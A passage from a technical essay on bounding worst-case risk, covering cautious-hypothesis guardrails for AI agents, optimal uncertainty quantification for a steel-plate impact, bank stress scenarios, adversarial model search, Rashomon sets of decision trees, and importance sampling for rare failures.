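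Xu also proves that no finite number of evaluations can establish that a search has missed nothing. Whatever points a method has examined, another peak could hold nearly all the probability and still be too far from those points to change the readings by more than the method's precision. The proof applies to methods that use only their measurements at the points they visited. An assessor who also knows something about the structure of the problem, such as how fast the probability can change between points, may be able to rule out a hidden peak.

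### A new search for every action

The posterior over hypotheses changes only when new data arrive, but the cautious hypothesis also depends on the proposed action and its context. The main worry is "impurity" if the company heats the reactor, but it may be "weak cooling" if the company slows the cooling pump. An agent that considers ten options at each of 50 steps therefore needs 500 searches, and each must finish before the agent acts.

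The exploding slot machine was small enough to avoid this problem. With 1,024 hypotheses and ten arms, a guardrail needed at most 10,240 harm probabilities before each pull. The number of hypotheses doubles with each extra feature, so 40 features would give about a trillion hypotheses.

Bengio and colleagues suggest amortised inference, training a network once so that it can quickly propose cautious hypotheses for any action. This moves most of the work to the training stage, but a mode missed there can affect every later decision. In the 2026 version of the system, a trained component called the Explainer can suggest relevant hypotheses for each question, and the system averages over them. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power from their safety argument, so it gives no protection if the Explainer fails to suggest a hypothesis that predicts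 the danger for those reasons.

A full hypothesis about the world may also be too large to handle for every action. Bengio and colleagues would like to derive bounds from partial explanations, like the short stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. Each candidate would be smaller, but the system would have to sum over everything the explanation leaves open, the counting step that makes MAP so hard.

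To tell whether a hypothesis belongs to the α-set, an assessor also needs the combined posterior probability of all the hypotheses more probable than it. Ranking partial explanations is harder in general than finding the best one. *Finding dissimilar explanations in Bayesian networks* (2018) cites a proof that finding the explanation at a given rank, such as the tenth most probable, is complete for a complexity class that nests one counting problem inside another.

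Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the α-set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. The reactor example shows one reason. A sampler that misses only "impurity" and gets the relative weights of the others right misplaces 0.9% of the posterior. Its estimate of the average explosion probability falls from 0.8% to 0.4%, but its estimate of the worst case in the α-set at α = 0.005 falls from 50% to 2%.

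## Reducing the search to a few extreme cases

Some sets of hypotheses have enough mathematical structure that the worst case must belong to a small family of extreme hypotheses. A computer can search that family instead of sampling the whole set.

### Limits from partial information

Engineers often know a few facts about an uncertain quantity, such as its range and average, without knowing its full distribution. In *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2018) turn such facts into limits on the probability of failure. They describe a system by a probability distribution for its inputs and a response function that gives the outcome for each setting of those inputs. The admissible set contains every pair of distribution and function that agrees with what the engineers know. Each pair is a hypothesis, so the admissible set is another kind of plausible set, but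 its members have no posteriors.

Let L be the lowest probability of failure in the admissible set and U the highest. If the true pair is in the set, then

L ≤ true probability of failure ≤ U

Nobody can tighten these limits without more information, because some admissible pairs come as close to each limit as one likes. Comparing them with ε, the largest acceptable probability of failure, gives one of three verdicts:

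| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| U ≤ ε | Certify: the system is safe even in the worst case |
| L > ε | De-certify: the system is unsafe even in the best case |
| L ≤ ε < U | Cannot decide: the information is insufficient |

Markov's inequality is the simplest example. Suppose the pressure in a pipe ranges from 0 to 1, the pipe bursts at 0.5 or more, and the average pressure is 0.02. To make bursts as likely as possible within that average, none of it should go to waste. A pressure above 0.5 uses more of the average than a burst needs, and a pressure between 0 and 0.5 uses some without causing a burst. The worst distribution therefore puts a probability p on exactly 0.5 and the rest on 0. Since p × 0.5 has to equal 0.02, p is 4%. In general, for an average m and a bursting point a above m,

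U = m / a

The lower limit is 0, because the pressure might always be 0.02. The engineers can certify the pipe if they accept a 5% chance of a burst, but they cannot decide if they accept only 1%. If the average were 0.6, there would be at least a 20% chance that the pressure is 0.5 or above, so they would de-certify the pipe under either standard.

The problem is old. According to *Towards Machine Wald* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2018), the Russian mathematician Chebyshev asked how much a segment of a rod could weigh, given the rod's length, weight, centre of gravity and moment of inertia. He solved it, and his student Markov supplied the proof.

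### Why a few points are enough

The pipe had one known average, and its worst distribution put all its probability on two points. *A Learning-Based Optimal Uncertainty Quantification Method and Its Application to Ballistic Impact Problems* (Sun and Liu, 2022) gives Winkler's general rule. If the engineers know K averages, they need to search only distributions on at most K + 1 points. These averages can include the average of a squared quantity or the probability of falling in some range.

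A distribution on three points shows why. Suppose the pressure is 0 with probability 0.94, 0.25 with probability 0.04 and 0.5 with probability 0.02, so the average is again 0.02. Moving half of the middle point's probability to 0 and the other half to 0.5 leaves the middle point empty and the average unchanged, but raises the chance of a burst from 2% to 4%.

The same step works whenever there are more than K + 1 points. Keeping the K averages fixed and the probabilities adding up to 1 gives K + 1 equations, so with more points than equations, we can always shift probability between the points and still satisfy them. The shift changes the chance of failure at a constant rate, so either the shift or its reverse does not lower that chance. Continuing in that direction until one point has zero probability removes that point.

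When there are several independent inputs, the argument applies to one input at a time while the others stay fixed. Owhadi and colleagues prove that each input then needs one more point than the number of constraints that involve it. If the response function is also unknown and all the constraints concern its values, only its values at combinations of these points matter. The search over infinitely many functions and distributions then becomes a search over a short list of numbers, which can still be difficult because there may be many local peaks.

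### Firing at a steel plate

Owhadi and colleagues applied the method to experiments at the California Institute of Technology in which a gun fires a steel ball 1.8 mm wide at a steel plate. The plate is 1.52 to 2.67 mm thick, and the ball hits it at 2.1 to 2.8 km/s, up to 30° from head-on. A formula fitted to 56 experiments gives the area of the hole. The researchers took the gunner's point of view, so they counted a shot as a failure if it made no hole.

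They assumed that thickness, angle and speed are independent and that the average hole is between 5.5 and 7.5 mm². At first they treated the formula as unknown, except for the most that each input can change the area: 8.86 mm² for thickness, 4.17 for angle and 7.20 for speed. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of independent quantities, then limits the probability of failure to

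exp(−2 × 5.5² / (8.86² + 4.17² + 7.20²)) = 66.4%

This limit is valid but loose. The best possible limit from the same information is 43.7%, and more information lowers it further:

| What the engineers know | Limit on the probability of no hole |
|---|---|
| Average hole and largest effect of each input, by McDiarmid's inequality | 66.4% |
| The same, best possible limit | 43.7% |
| Average hole and the formula | 37.9% |
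| Also that the median angle is 15° | 36.5% |
| Also that the median speed is 2.45 km/s | 30.0% |
| Also that the angle is always 30° | 28.0% |
| The formula and the full distribution (all combinations equally likely) | 3.8% |

Each of the three rows that begin with "also" adds one fact to the 37.9% case. The gap between 37.9% and 3.8% comes from missing information, so a better calculation with the same facts could not close it.

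When the formula is known, the only constraint is on the average hole size, so each input needs at most two points. In the worst case the computer found, only thickness took two values. The plate had its minimum thickness 62.1% of the time and its maximum the other 37.9%. Every shot hit head-on at 2.289 km/s, the fastest a head-on shot can travel without piercing the thickest plate.

The formula shows why this combination is so bad. At that speed, a head-on shot makes a hole of about 8.86 mm² in the thinnest plate. To bring the average up to 5.5 mm², 62.1% of the plates must be thin, leaving 37.9% that the ball fails to pierce. A faster shot would pierce the thick plates too. A slower or more slanting shot would make smaller holes in the thin plates, so more of the plates would have to be thin to reach the same average.

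Thickness is therefore the critical input. Tighter manufacturing would exclude the extreme plates and should lower the limit. Reducing the maximum angle would not lower it, because the worst case is already head-on. A narrower range of speeds wouldn't help either if it still included 2.289 km/s. Other information about speed can lower the limit if it excludes the worst case. For example, a median of 2.45 km/s means the shots can't all travel at 2.289 km/s, and the limit falls to 30.0%.

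The reduction to two points per input is a theorem, but the 37.9% figure comes from an optimiser. Owhadi and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate answers and repeatedly combines and alters them, and ran the formula about 15,300 times. The case it found proves that the best limit is at least 37.9%. It has not been proved that the limit is no higher, and setting an upper limit too low is the dangerous error. By contrast, 66.4% and 43.7% come from proved formulas. Sun and Liu, who used a neural network and a faster optimiser on a similar problem, also had no guarantee of finding the global maximum, so they repeated each calculation about 50 times from random starting points.

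When the verdict is "cannot decide", the same calculations can help choose the next experiment. Suppose the gunner accepts a 30% chance of failure and could measure the share of shots that travel at 2.45 km/s or more. In every admissible case where the chance of failure is above 30%, that share is at most 59.9%. A measured share of 70% would therefore certify the gun, but 50% would leave the verdict undecided. If the gunner accepted only a 10% chance of failure, the share would have to exceed 90% to certify the gun. An experiment can also give a result that no admissible case allows, which proves that one of the assumptions is wrong.

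### What more information buys

A factory whose plates all have either the minimum or the maximum thickness is implausible, and it remains admissible only because the analysis includes no other information about thickness. In December 2025, Jin and Sun extended the method to use more detailed information in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains*. They divide each input's range into intervals and specify the probability of each interval, and optionally the average value and average squared value within it.

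The paper's largest example is a magnesium plate hit by a steel ball, with ten uncertain inputs. The plate fails if its back bulges by more than 0.93 cm, which happens about 1.34% of the time when all the inputs are uniformly distributed. With only the ranges of the inputs, the limits on the probability of failure are 0% and 100%. Adding the average and average square over each whole range lowers the upper limit to 8.9%. Using only the probabilities of eight intervals instead lowers it to 4.9%. With the probability, average and average square for each of eight intervals, the limits are 1.31% and 1.36%.

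That last result requires 24 numbers for each input, or 240 in all, which Jin and Sun could supply because they had chosen the true distribution. Engineers who had that many numbers would already nearly know the distribution. Jin and Sun also computed the limits with a neural network that imitates the impact simulator, because each run of the simulator takes about 11 minutes. The network was accurate on test cases, but the limits don't account for its errors.

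Rare failures are harder to bound. For a roof truss with a failure probability of about 0.5 in a million, the best upper limit was 86 in a million, more than 100 times too high, and the lower limit stayed at zero. Jin and Sun had detailed information about only four of the eight inputs to that calculation. Their method also requires independent inputs with bounded ranges, and they say that rare failures in systems with many inputs remain a challenge.

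The information is often uncertain too, because engineers usually estimate an average from a limited number of measurements. Owhadi and Scovel point out that even the meaning of "best possible limit" becomes unclear when the evidence includes random samples. One could allow a range of averages, but choosing its width brings back the problem of deciding what counts as consistent with the evidence.

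### The worst plausible loss for a bank

Stress testers at banks usually assume one distribution of economic shocks and look for the worst scenario it allows. In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) look for the worst scenario within a set distance of the average one. Their measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is roughly the number of standard deviations from the average, adjusted for correlations. If two quantities usually move in opposite directions, a scenario in which both rise is further from the average than one in which the first rises and the second falls.

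Let x be the list of shocks, C their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary and how they move together, and k the largest distance allowed. The plausible scenarios fill an ellipsoid:

xᵀC⁻¹x ≤ k²

Suppose the loss is linear, b·x, where b lists the loss per unit of each shock. Substituting x = C^(1/2)z turns the ellipsoid into a sphere of radius k and the loss into (C^(1/2)b)·z. This is largest when z points in the same direction as C^(1/2)b and reaches the surface of the sphere. The worst loss and the scenario that causes it are therefore

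worst loss = k × s, at x = k × Cb / s, where s = √(bᵀCb)

Here s is the standard deviation of the loss, so the worst loss is simply k standard deviations.

Suppose a bank loses €10 million for each standard deviation that unemployment rises and €1 million for each standard deviation that interest rates rise, and the two have a correlation of −0.5. Then s = √(100 − 10 + 1) = 9.54. With k = 2, the worst loss is €19.1 million, which occurs when unemployment rises by 1.99 standard deviations and interest rates *fall* by 0.84.

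The worst scenario includes a fall in interest rates, even though that helps the bank. *A severity function approach to scenario selection* (Mokinski, 2017) explains why with an example in the same proportions. Unemployment matters much more to the loss, and a fall in interest rates makes a large rise in unemployment more plausible. If interest rates rose by 0.84 instead, unemployment could rise by only 1.15 within the same distance, and the loss would be €12.4 million. A tester who moves every factor against the bank at once can therefore get a milder scenario than the worst one.

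Real losses are rarely linear, so Breuer and colleagues searched the ellipsoid numerically. They studied €1 million of loans to 100 borrowers, with an expected profit of about €16,000. A hand-picked scenario in which the economy shrinks by 3% was 5.42 standard deviations from the average. For Swiss franc loans to borrowers with weak credit ratings, this scenario lowered expected profit by only about €50. The worst scenario at the same distance produced a loss of about €98,000, more than the €80,000 of capital that regulators required. The main cause was the exchange rate, which the hand-picked scenario did not target.

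Looking at one factor at a time would also have missed part of the loss. In the worst scenario within 4 standard deviations, the exchange rate alone explained 65% of the loss, and the other factors alone explained less than 1%. The rest came from the factors acting together, because a stronger franc increases what borrowers owe and makes more of them default.

A tester could not find the worst case by scaling up a milder one. For borrowers with better credit ratings, the worst scenario within 4 standard deviations had a weaker franc, which slightly reduced the bank's income. Within 6 standard deviations, the worst scenario had a much stronger franc, which caused mass defaults.

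### More factors, larger losses

Earlier stress testers chose the ellipsoid by its probability, for example by making it hold 95% of the distribution. This makes the worst loss depend on how many factors they list. Each extra factor adds its own random variation to the distance, so the ellipsoid has to grow to keep 95% inside. For normally distributed factors, the square of the radius is the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per factor. The table applies this to the bank above, adding factors that have no effect on its losses and no correlation with the other factors:

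| Number of factors | Radius holding 95% | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.45 | €23 million |
| 10 | 4.28 | €41 million |
| 150 | 13.4 | €128 million |
| 310 | 18.8 | €179 million |

Breuer and colleagues describe two managers with the same portfolio of foreign bonds. One divides interest rates into more maturities, so she has 310 risk factors while the other has 150. She calculates a worst loss 1.4 times as high. As with the reactor's 100 contaminants, the answer depends on how finely someone describes the problem, but here the extra detail exaggerates the danger instead of hiding it.

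Their remedy is to fix the radius instead of the probability. For the linear portfolio, the worst loss is then k × s however many irrelevant factors the manager adds. However, the ellipsoid no longer holds a fixed share of the distribution. A radius of 2.45 holds 95% with two factors but only about 18% with ten. But most scenarios outside the ellipsoid are unusual in ways that do not hurt the bank. With normally distributed factors, the chance of a loss above 2.45 × s is about 0.7% in both cases.

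Mokinski's method, from a discussion paper of Germany's central bank, lets the user set the probability of a worse outcome directly. The user writes a severity function that scores how much each scenario would hurt, and decides what share of scenarios should score lower, such as 99%. The method then picks the most probable scenario at that level of severity. If the score is linear and the factors are normally distributed, this is the same scenario that an ellipsoid with k = 2.33 gives. For German banks, the method produced a two-year recession with little difference between short-term and long-term interest rates. The result depends heavily on the severity function, which the user may have to guess.

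Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024), in *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, do not need a separate severity function because they simulate the banks as well. Their model covers the euro area economies and about 90 banks, and lets cuts in lending feed back into the economy. They simulate many possible futures, varying the model's uncertain parameters as well as the shocks, and select those in which the banks' capital falls below a chosen level. The selected scenarios therefore have a probability, which takes into account some uncertainty about the model itself.

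The ECB relied more on the banks' own judgement in its 2026 reverse stress test, which targeted a three-percentage-point fall in each bank's main capital ratio. It found that banks needed to make their stories and the financial effects they calculated more consistent. *Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026) reports that some banks focused mainly on tariffs. A systematic search would have considered more combinations, but only of the risk factors that someone had put in the model.

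### The worst distribution near a baseline

An ellipsoid limits how extreme a single scenario may be. It is also possible to limit how far the whole distribution may be from a baseline, an approach that Aikman and colleagues trace to work by Breuer and Csiszár in 2013. The distance is the relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the baseline gives outcome i probability p_i and the alternative gives it q_i, then

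D = sum of q_i × ln(q_i / p_i)

If D is small, we would need to collect data for a long time to tell the two apart, as with the two hypotheses about the shuttle's seals.

Now let ℓ_i be the loss in outcome i, and look for the alternative with the highest average loss among those with D no greater than a limit κ. The answer multiplies each baseline probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss:

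q_i = p_i × exp(θℓ_i) / M, where M = sum of p_j × exp(θℓ_j)

The number θ is positive, and the assessor raises it until D reaches κ. Here is an invented example with θ = 0.2:

| Loss (€ million) | Baseline probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 83.0% |
| 1 | 9% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 6.8% |

The average loss rises from €0.19 million to €0.78 million. D is about 0.076, so if the worst case is true, it would take about 30 observations on average to move even odds to 10 to 1 in its favour.

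To see that no other distribution does worse, take any alternative r within the limit and measure its relative entropy from q instead of from the baseline. Substituting the formula for q gives

D(r from q) = D(r from baseline) − θ × (average loss under r) + ln M

Relative entropy is never negative, so

average loss under r ≤ (κ + ln M) / θ

When q has D equal to κ, its average loss equals the right-hand side, so q is the worst case. This reduces the search over all distributions to a search for one number, θ. Unlike the steel-plate calculation, this search can safely stop early, because the inequality holds for every positive θ and a poor choice can only make the limit too high.

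When the baseline is normal and the loss is linear, the reweighting keeps the shape of the distribution and moves its centre to the same worst scenario that the ellipsoid method finds at distance k = √(2κ). Hansen and Sargent's cautious decision-maker fears slightly lower growth, which is a shift of this kind.

The exponential factor makes M infinite for every positive θ if losses have no maximum and their baseline probability falls more slowly than exponentially as the loss grows. The worst average loss is then also infinite, however small κ is.

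The method also can't introduce a danger that the baseline leaves out, because reweighting an outcome with probability zero leaves it at zero. If a simulator of the reactor doesn't model contaminants, the worst distribution near its predictions won't include an explosion caused by a contaminant.

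## Searching for a model that fits the data and predicts differently

If the baseline is a neural network, an assessor can look for dangers it leaves out by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The adjusted network must still fit the training data but make a different prediction about the case at hand. If the assessor finds such a network, the data alone do not determine which prediction is right.

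### Adversarial models

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, call the altered network an adversarial model. Let w be the weights of the original network, which serves as the reference, and let x be the new input. A network with weights v is a (γ, Λ)-adversarial model if

|log p(w | D) − log p(v | D)| ≤ γ

distance(prediction of w at x, prediction of v at x) ≥ Λ

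Here γ limits how far apart the log posteriors may be, and Λ is the smallest difference in prediction that counts as disagreement. With γ = 2.3, the new network can be as little as one-tenth as probable as the reference, the same cut-off as in the shuttle example.

An adversarial model has different weights from the original network and makes a different prediction on the same input, yet fits the training data equally well. Its existence shows that the data do not determine the prediction. For example, a network trained on photos of cats and dogs may classify a lion as a cat. Lions share features with both animals, so another network can fit the same photos equally well and classify the lion as a dog. An adversarial input, by contrast, is an image or text that someone has altered to fool a fixed network, and it exposes a flaw in that network alone.

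### How the search works

The search looks for a change δ to the weights that solves this problem:

maximise distance(prediction of w at x, prediction of w + δ at x)

subject to log p(w | D) − log p(w + δ | D) ≤ γ

Schweighofer and colleagues replace the strict limit with a penalty. Their algorithm, QUAM, repeatedly adjusts the weights to minimise

−distance + c × (training loss − reference loss − γ)

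The training loss is the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer) over the training data. The penalty weight c starts small, so the search can pass through networks that fit too badly. It grows each round, which pushes the search back towards a good fit. The algorithm keeps the network within the limit that disagrees most.

Maximising the distance directly kept producing similar networks, which were often just more confident in the original answer. The researchers therefore ran one search for each possible class, maximising the log probability of that class instead of the distance.

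Suppose the reference loss is 0.30, γ is 0.02, and a search is run to raise the probability of the class "explosion". Network A gives that class a probability of 60% and has a loss of 0.35, while network B gives it 40% and has a loss of 0.31. The quantity to minimise is 0.51 + 0.03c for A and 0.92 − 0.01c for B. It is lower for A until c reaches about 10, and then lower for B, the only one of the two with a loss within the limit of 0.32.

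To score the uncertainty of a prediction, QUAM uses every network visited during its search. It measures how much each network disagrees with the reference and weights that network in proportion to exp(−loss / T), where T is the temperature. The researchers tuned T separately for different tasks, to values between 0.0005 and 0.05. If one network's loss is 0.01 higher than another's, it gets 82% as much weight at T = 0.05 but only about two billionths as much at T = 0.0005. The score can rank inputs by uncertainty, but it is not a true average over the posterior, because the search determines which networks are included.

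The algorithm's limit on fit is also much looser than the definition suggests. The definition limits the log posterior, which sums over all the training data, while the algorithm limits the average loss. For 60,000 training images, a slack of 0.001 in the average loss becomes 60 in the log posterior, so the new network could be about 10^26 times less probable. The algorithm also estimates the loss from small random batches, so a network that passes this check may still exceed the limit on the full training set. "Fits the data" here therefore means roughly "performs about as well", which allows far more hypotheses than a cut-off on the posterior would.

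### Making harm the objective

To look for danger instead of disagreement, an assessor only has to change what the search maximises:

| Search | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Any disagreement | distance(prediction of w at x, prediction of v at x) |
| Predicted harm | log P(harm given x, under v) |

If the assessor keeps the limit on fit, this is a worst-case rule whose plausible set consists of networks. If the assessor instead drops the limit and adds the log posterior to the new objective, the search maximises the logarithm of p × h, as the product rule does. The theorem behind the α-set doesn't apply here, because network weights vary continuously.

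Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, ran this search on ordinary classifiers to measure how arbitrary their predictions were. They maximised the probability of each class in turn among networks with nearly the best loss. One of their datasets was COMPAS, which records whether criminal defendants were arrested again, so one of the two searches for each defendant looked for the highest plausible risk of rearrest. They did not use the results to approve or block anything. There appears to be no published test of the search as a guardrail for an AI system's actions.

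Such a test would have to deal with contrived hypotheses. A large network's output for one unusual input can often be changed while its outputs for the training examples barely change. This resembles the hypothesis that the shuttle's seals fail only on the next flight. The approximate posterior in QUAM's weights does not penalize such hypotheses, because it uses only the training loss, with no simplicity prior. A guardrail based on this search might therefore reject nearly everything. One possible remedy is to measure how easily the search finds a network that predicts differently. QUAM partly does this by including the intermediate networks in its score.

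### Why ordinary ensembles agree too much

The usual way to get several predictions from neural networks is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random weights. Each network learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. The features that best predict the answer reduce the loss fastest, so all the networks tend to learn those features first and then stay near the solutions that use them. The networks may differ in millions of weights and still rely on the same features. Nothing in their training rewards a different prediction about the new input, so an ensemble can have a missing mode however many networks it contains.

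Schweighofer and colleagues demonstrated this with 63 points in three clusters, one for each class, and a new point away from all of them. They first trained networks to fit the 63 points while giving the new point a chosen prediction, which showed that a well-fitting network could assign it to any of the three classes. But one of those classes never appeared among the predictions for the new point from 50 ordinarily trained networks, or from 1,000 samples from dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Adversarial search found networks that predicted that class.

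They also compared which pixels the networks relied on when classifying handwritten digits. Adversarial models used more varied clues than ensemble members did, but the difference was large for familiar kinds of images and small for unfamiliar ones. That is a limitation for an assessor, who most needs variety in unfamiliar situations.

### Results and cost in 2023

The main experiments used an image classifier with 21.5 million weights and 1,000 classes. Two test sets contain images that standard classifiers confidently mislabel. ImageNet-O has images of things outside those classes, and ImageNet-A has natural photos of things inside them. A good uncertainty score should be higher for these images than for ordinary ones. The AUROC is the chance that the score is higher for a random image from the test set than for a random ordinary image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column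 applies the same measure to the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images.

| Source of the uncertainty score | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-A | Own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original network alone | 0.626 | 0.792 | 0.867 |
| Ensemble of retrained last layers | 0.562 | 0.686 | 0.657 |
| Dropout | 0.680 | 0.827 | 0.796 |
| Ensemble of ten whole networks | 0.709 | 0.874 | 0.780 |
| Adversarial model search | 0.753 | 0.872 | 0.904 |

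The search beat the best ensemble on ImageNet-O and tied with it on ImageNet-A. However, the researchers chose the search's learning rate and penalty schedule using these two datasets, so the results probably overstate its performance somewhat.

The most informative comparison is between the search and the retrained last layers. To save time, the search changed only the last layer, which has 1.3 million weights, so both methods used the same features. With the earlier layers fixed, ordinary training has essentially one best solution, and repeated runs end up close to it. The search did much better with the same layer because it looked for disagreement.

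Changing only the last layer saves a lot of computing, because the earlier layers need to process each image only once. But it can miss dangers. If the earlier layers of a reactor model discard the readings that would reveal a contaminant, changing the last layer can't recover them.

Even with this shortcut, the search took about 45 seconds of GPU time per image, compared with about 4 seconds for the much smaller digit classifier. At that rate, an agent that needed 500 checks would wait more than six hours on one GPU. A search for harm would target one class instead of 1,000, so it could take far less computing. An ensemble, by contrast, takes a lot of computing to train but little for each new prediction. Training one more ensemble member took more computing than running the search on all of ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A.

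### Later work and language models

Some later researchers chose methods that need less computation over more thorough searches. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) points out that Hsu and Calmon's method needs a separate training run for every combination of input and class, and proposes dropout instead. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) also uses dropout to produce large sets of nearly equivalent models. Dropout gives an assessor many models quickly, but does not steer those models towards a particular danger.

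Schweighofer and colleagues suggested making their search cheaper with low-rank adaptation, which freezes a large model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Researchers now use adapters to measure uncertainty in language models, but mostly by sampling. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) gives one model several adapters and measures their disagreement about each token:

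disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. If one adapter gives "safe" a probability of 100% and another gives "unsafe" 100%, their disagreement is one bit. If both give each word 50%, their disagreement is zero, because both predict that the two outcomes are equally likely. Measuring disagreement therefore separates uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty due to chance, but only for the adapters that someone has trained.

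*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to adversarial search because it deliberately changes a model's weights. The method increases the loss on selected examples that the model already answers correctly and confidently, while trying to preserve its behaviour elsewhere. This is meant to create uncertain answers for training a probe, a small add-on that estimates the model's uncertainty. The changed model is not a plausible alternative, because it does worse on questions the data had settled.

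We know of no language-model version of QUAM from 2025 or 2026. One could train an adapter to answer "yes" when asked whether an action would cause serious harm, while limiting its loss on other questions. But those questions would have to include many about harmless actions, or an adapter that answers "yes" to everything would pass.

### Exact search in small model classes

For simple models, a search can also prove that no well-fitting model predicts differently. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and predict "yes" if the total is high enough. For each person in a dataset, they looked for the most accurate linear classifier that reversed the original prediction for that person. If its error rate was within a set tolerance of the best, the prediction depended on an arbitrary choice of model.

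They used integer programming, which handles problems where some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each person has a variable that is 1 if the classifier gets that person wrong and 0 otherwise. The solver gives the fewest errors it has found and a proven lower limit on the number possible. An assessor could require the classifier to predict harm for a proposed action. If the proven lower limit is then above the error tolerance, this certifies that no linear classifier with those features can predict harm and stay within the tolerance.

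On COMPAS, with a tolerance of one percentage point, 44% of people could get the opposite prediction from some competing classifier, and a single competing classifier could reverse 17% of the predictions. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 classifiers with a standard package, they missed most of these conflicts, finding only 10% and 7% respectively.

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) extended this to models that predict probabilities. They calculated the lowest and highest risk that any nearly optimal logistic regression gives a person. The highest risk is the result of applying the worst-case rule to that model class. To find it, they required the model to give the person a risk of at least 10%, 20% and so on, and checked how well it could still fit the data. These fitting problems have no local optima worse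 than the best fit, so a standard solver can find it. In one illustration, one model gave a case a risk of 9.3%, while another with almost the same loss gave it 40%.

On data about sleep apnea, nearly optimal models could change 95.8% of the risk estimates by at least 20 percentage points, but no single model could change more than 1.2% of them by that much. A guardrail that searches afresh for every action might similarly reject nearly every action because of a different model each time, although no one model predicts harm from more than a few of them.

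Decision trees, which classify cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow an even more complete search. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, listed every nearly optimal tree for several real datasets. The statistician Leo Breiman had named the effect after *Rashomon*, a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The score for each tree is

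error rate + λ × number of leaves

where a leaf is an end point of the tree and lower scores are better. The charge per leaf works like a simplicity prior. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is at most 1 + ε times the best.

Even with at most four levels of questions and ten yes-or-no features, there are more than 9 × 10^20 possible trees, so the program, TreeFARMS, has to rule out most of them in groups. Suppose the best score is 0.20 and ε is 0.1, which makes the limit 0.22. If a half-built tree has six leaves that each add 0.01 to its score, and its finished leaves already misclassify 17% of the data, its score is at least 0.23, so the program can discard it and every tree that extends it.

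On Monk2, a small test dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds, while a standard Bayesian sampler found 488 different trees in the same time. There can be too many trees to store, and one setting for COMPAS gave 10^12. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop after a chosen number and know that no better tree is missing.

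*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that small sets of models could show nearly the same amount of disagreement as roughly 2 million trees from TreeFARMS, because the researchers varied both the training data and the model settings. This suggests that a small set may be enough to measure how common disagreement is, but it could still miss the one tree that predicts harm from a particular action.

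## Steering simulations towards rare failures

The searches in the last section changed the model, but sometimes the assessor trusts one hypothesis and can simulate it, and the danger lies in rare scenarios that it allows. The old rocket, with its one failure in 1,000 flights, was one such case. Plain sampling needs about 100/p runs to measure a small failure probability p to within 10%. Engineers therefore use methods that make failures more common in the simulation, and they correct for this when they need a probability.

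### Three tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) considers systems that a tester can run but can't analyse from the inside. The tester controls the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the actions of other drivers, and a model gives the probability of each sequence of disturbances. Falsification looks for any sequence that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable failing sequence. Failure probability estimation adds up the probability of all the failing sequences. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification and estimation as well as formal methods, which analyse every state that a system can reach.

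For some systems, engineers learn little from finding a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that an oncoming car can always swerve into our lane at the last moment, so a search for a crash will almost always succeed. Finding the most likely failure is more useful, but it doesn't give the total risk. Suppose a drone has one crash scenario with a probability of one in a million and 10,000 others with a probability of one in a billion each. The total is 11 in a million, so fixing the most likely scenario removes only about 9% of the risk.

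### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the total by drawing scenarios from a proposal distribution, which produces failures more often than the real one. Let q(x) be the probability of scenario x under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

P(failure) = sum of p(x) over failing x = sum of q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] over failing x

The right-hand side is the average score of a draw from q, if a failing draw scores p(x)/q(x) and any other draw scores 0. The tester therefore draws N scenarios from q, runs them and calculates

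estimate = (1/N) × sum of p(x) / q(x) over the draws that fail

Each simulated scenario x has weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its real probability and q(x) is its probability under the proposal distribution. If the proposal makes a scenario 1,000 times as common as it really is, each occurrence counts for a thousandth. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failing scenario.

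Suppose a system fails when a standard normal quantity exceeds 5, which has a probability of about 2.87 × 10^−7. Plain sampling would need about 3.5 × 10^8 draws for a relative error of 10%. Now draw from a normal distribution centred on 5 instead, with the same standard deviation. About half the draws fail, and the ratio of the two densities gives each failing draw the weight

exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 5)²/2) = exp(12.5 − 5x)

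A draw at 5.1 gets a weight of 2.3 × 10^−6, a draw at 6 gets 2.5 × 10^−8, and a draw at 4.9 scores zero because the system doesn't fail.

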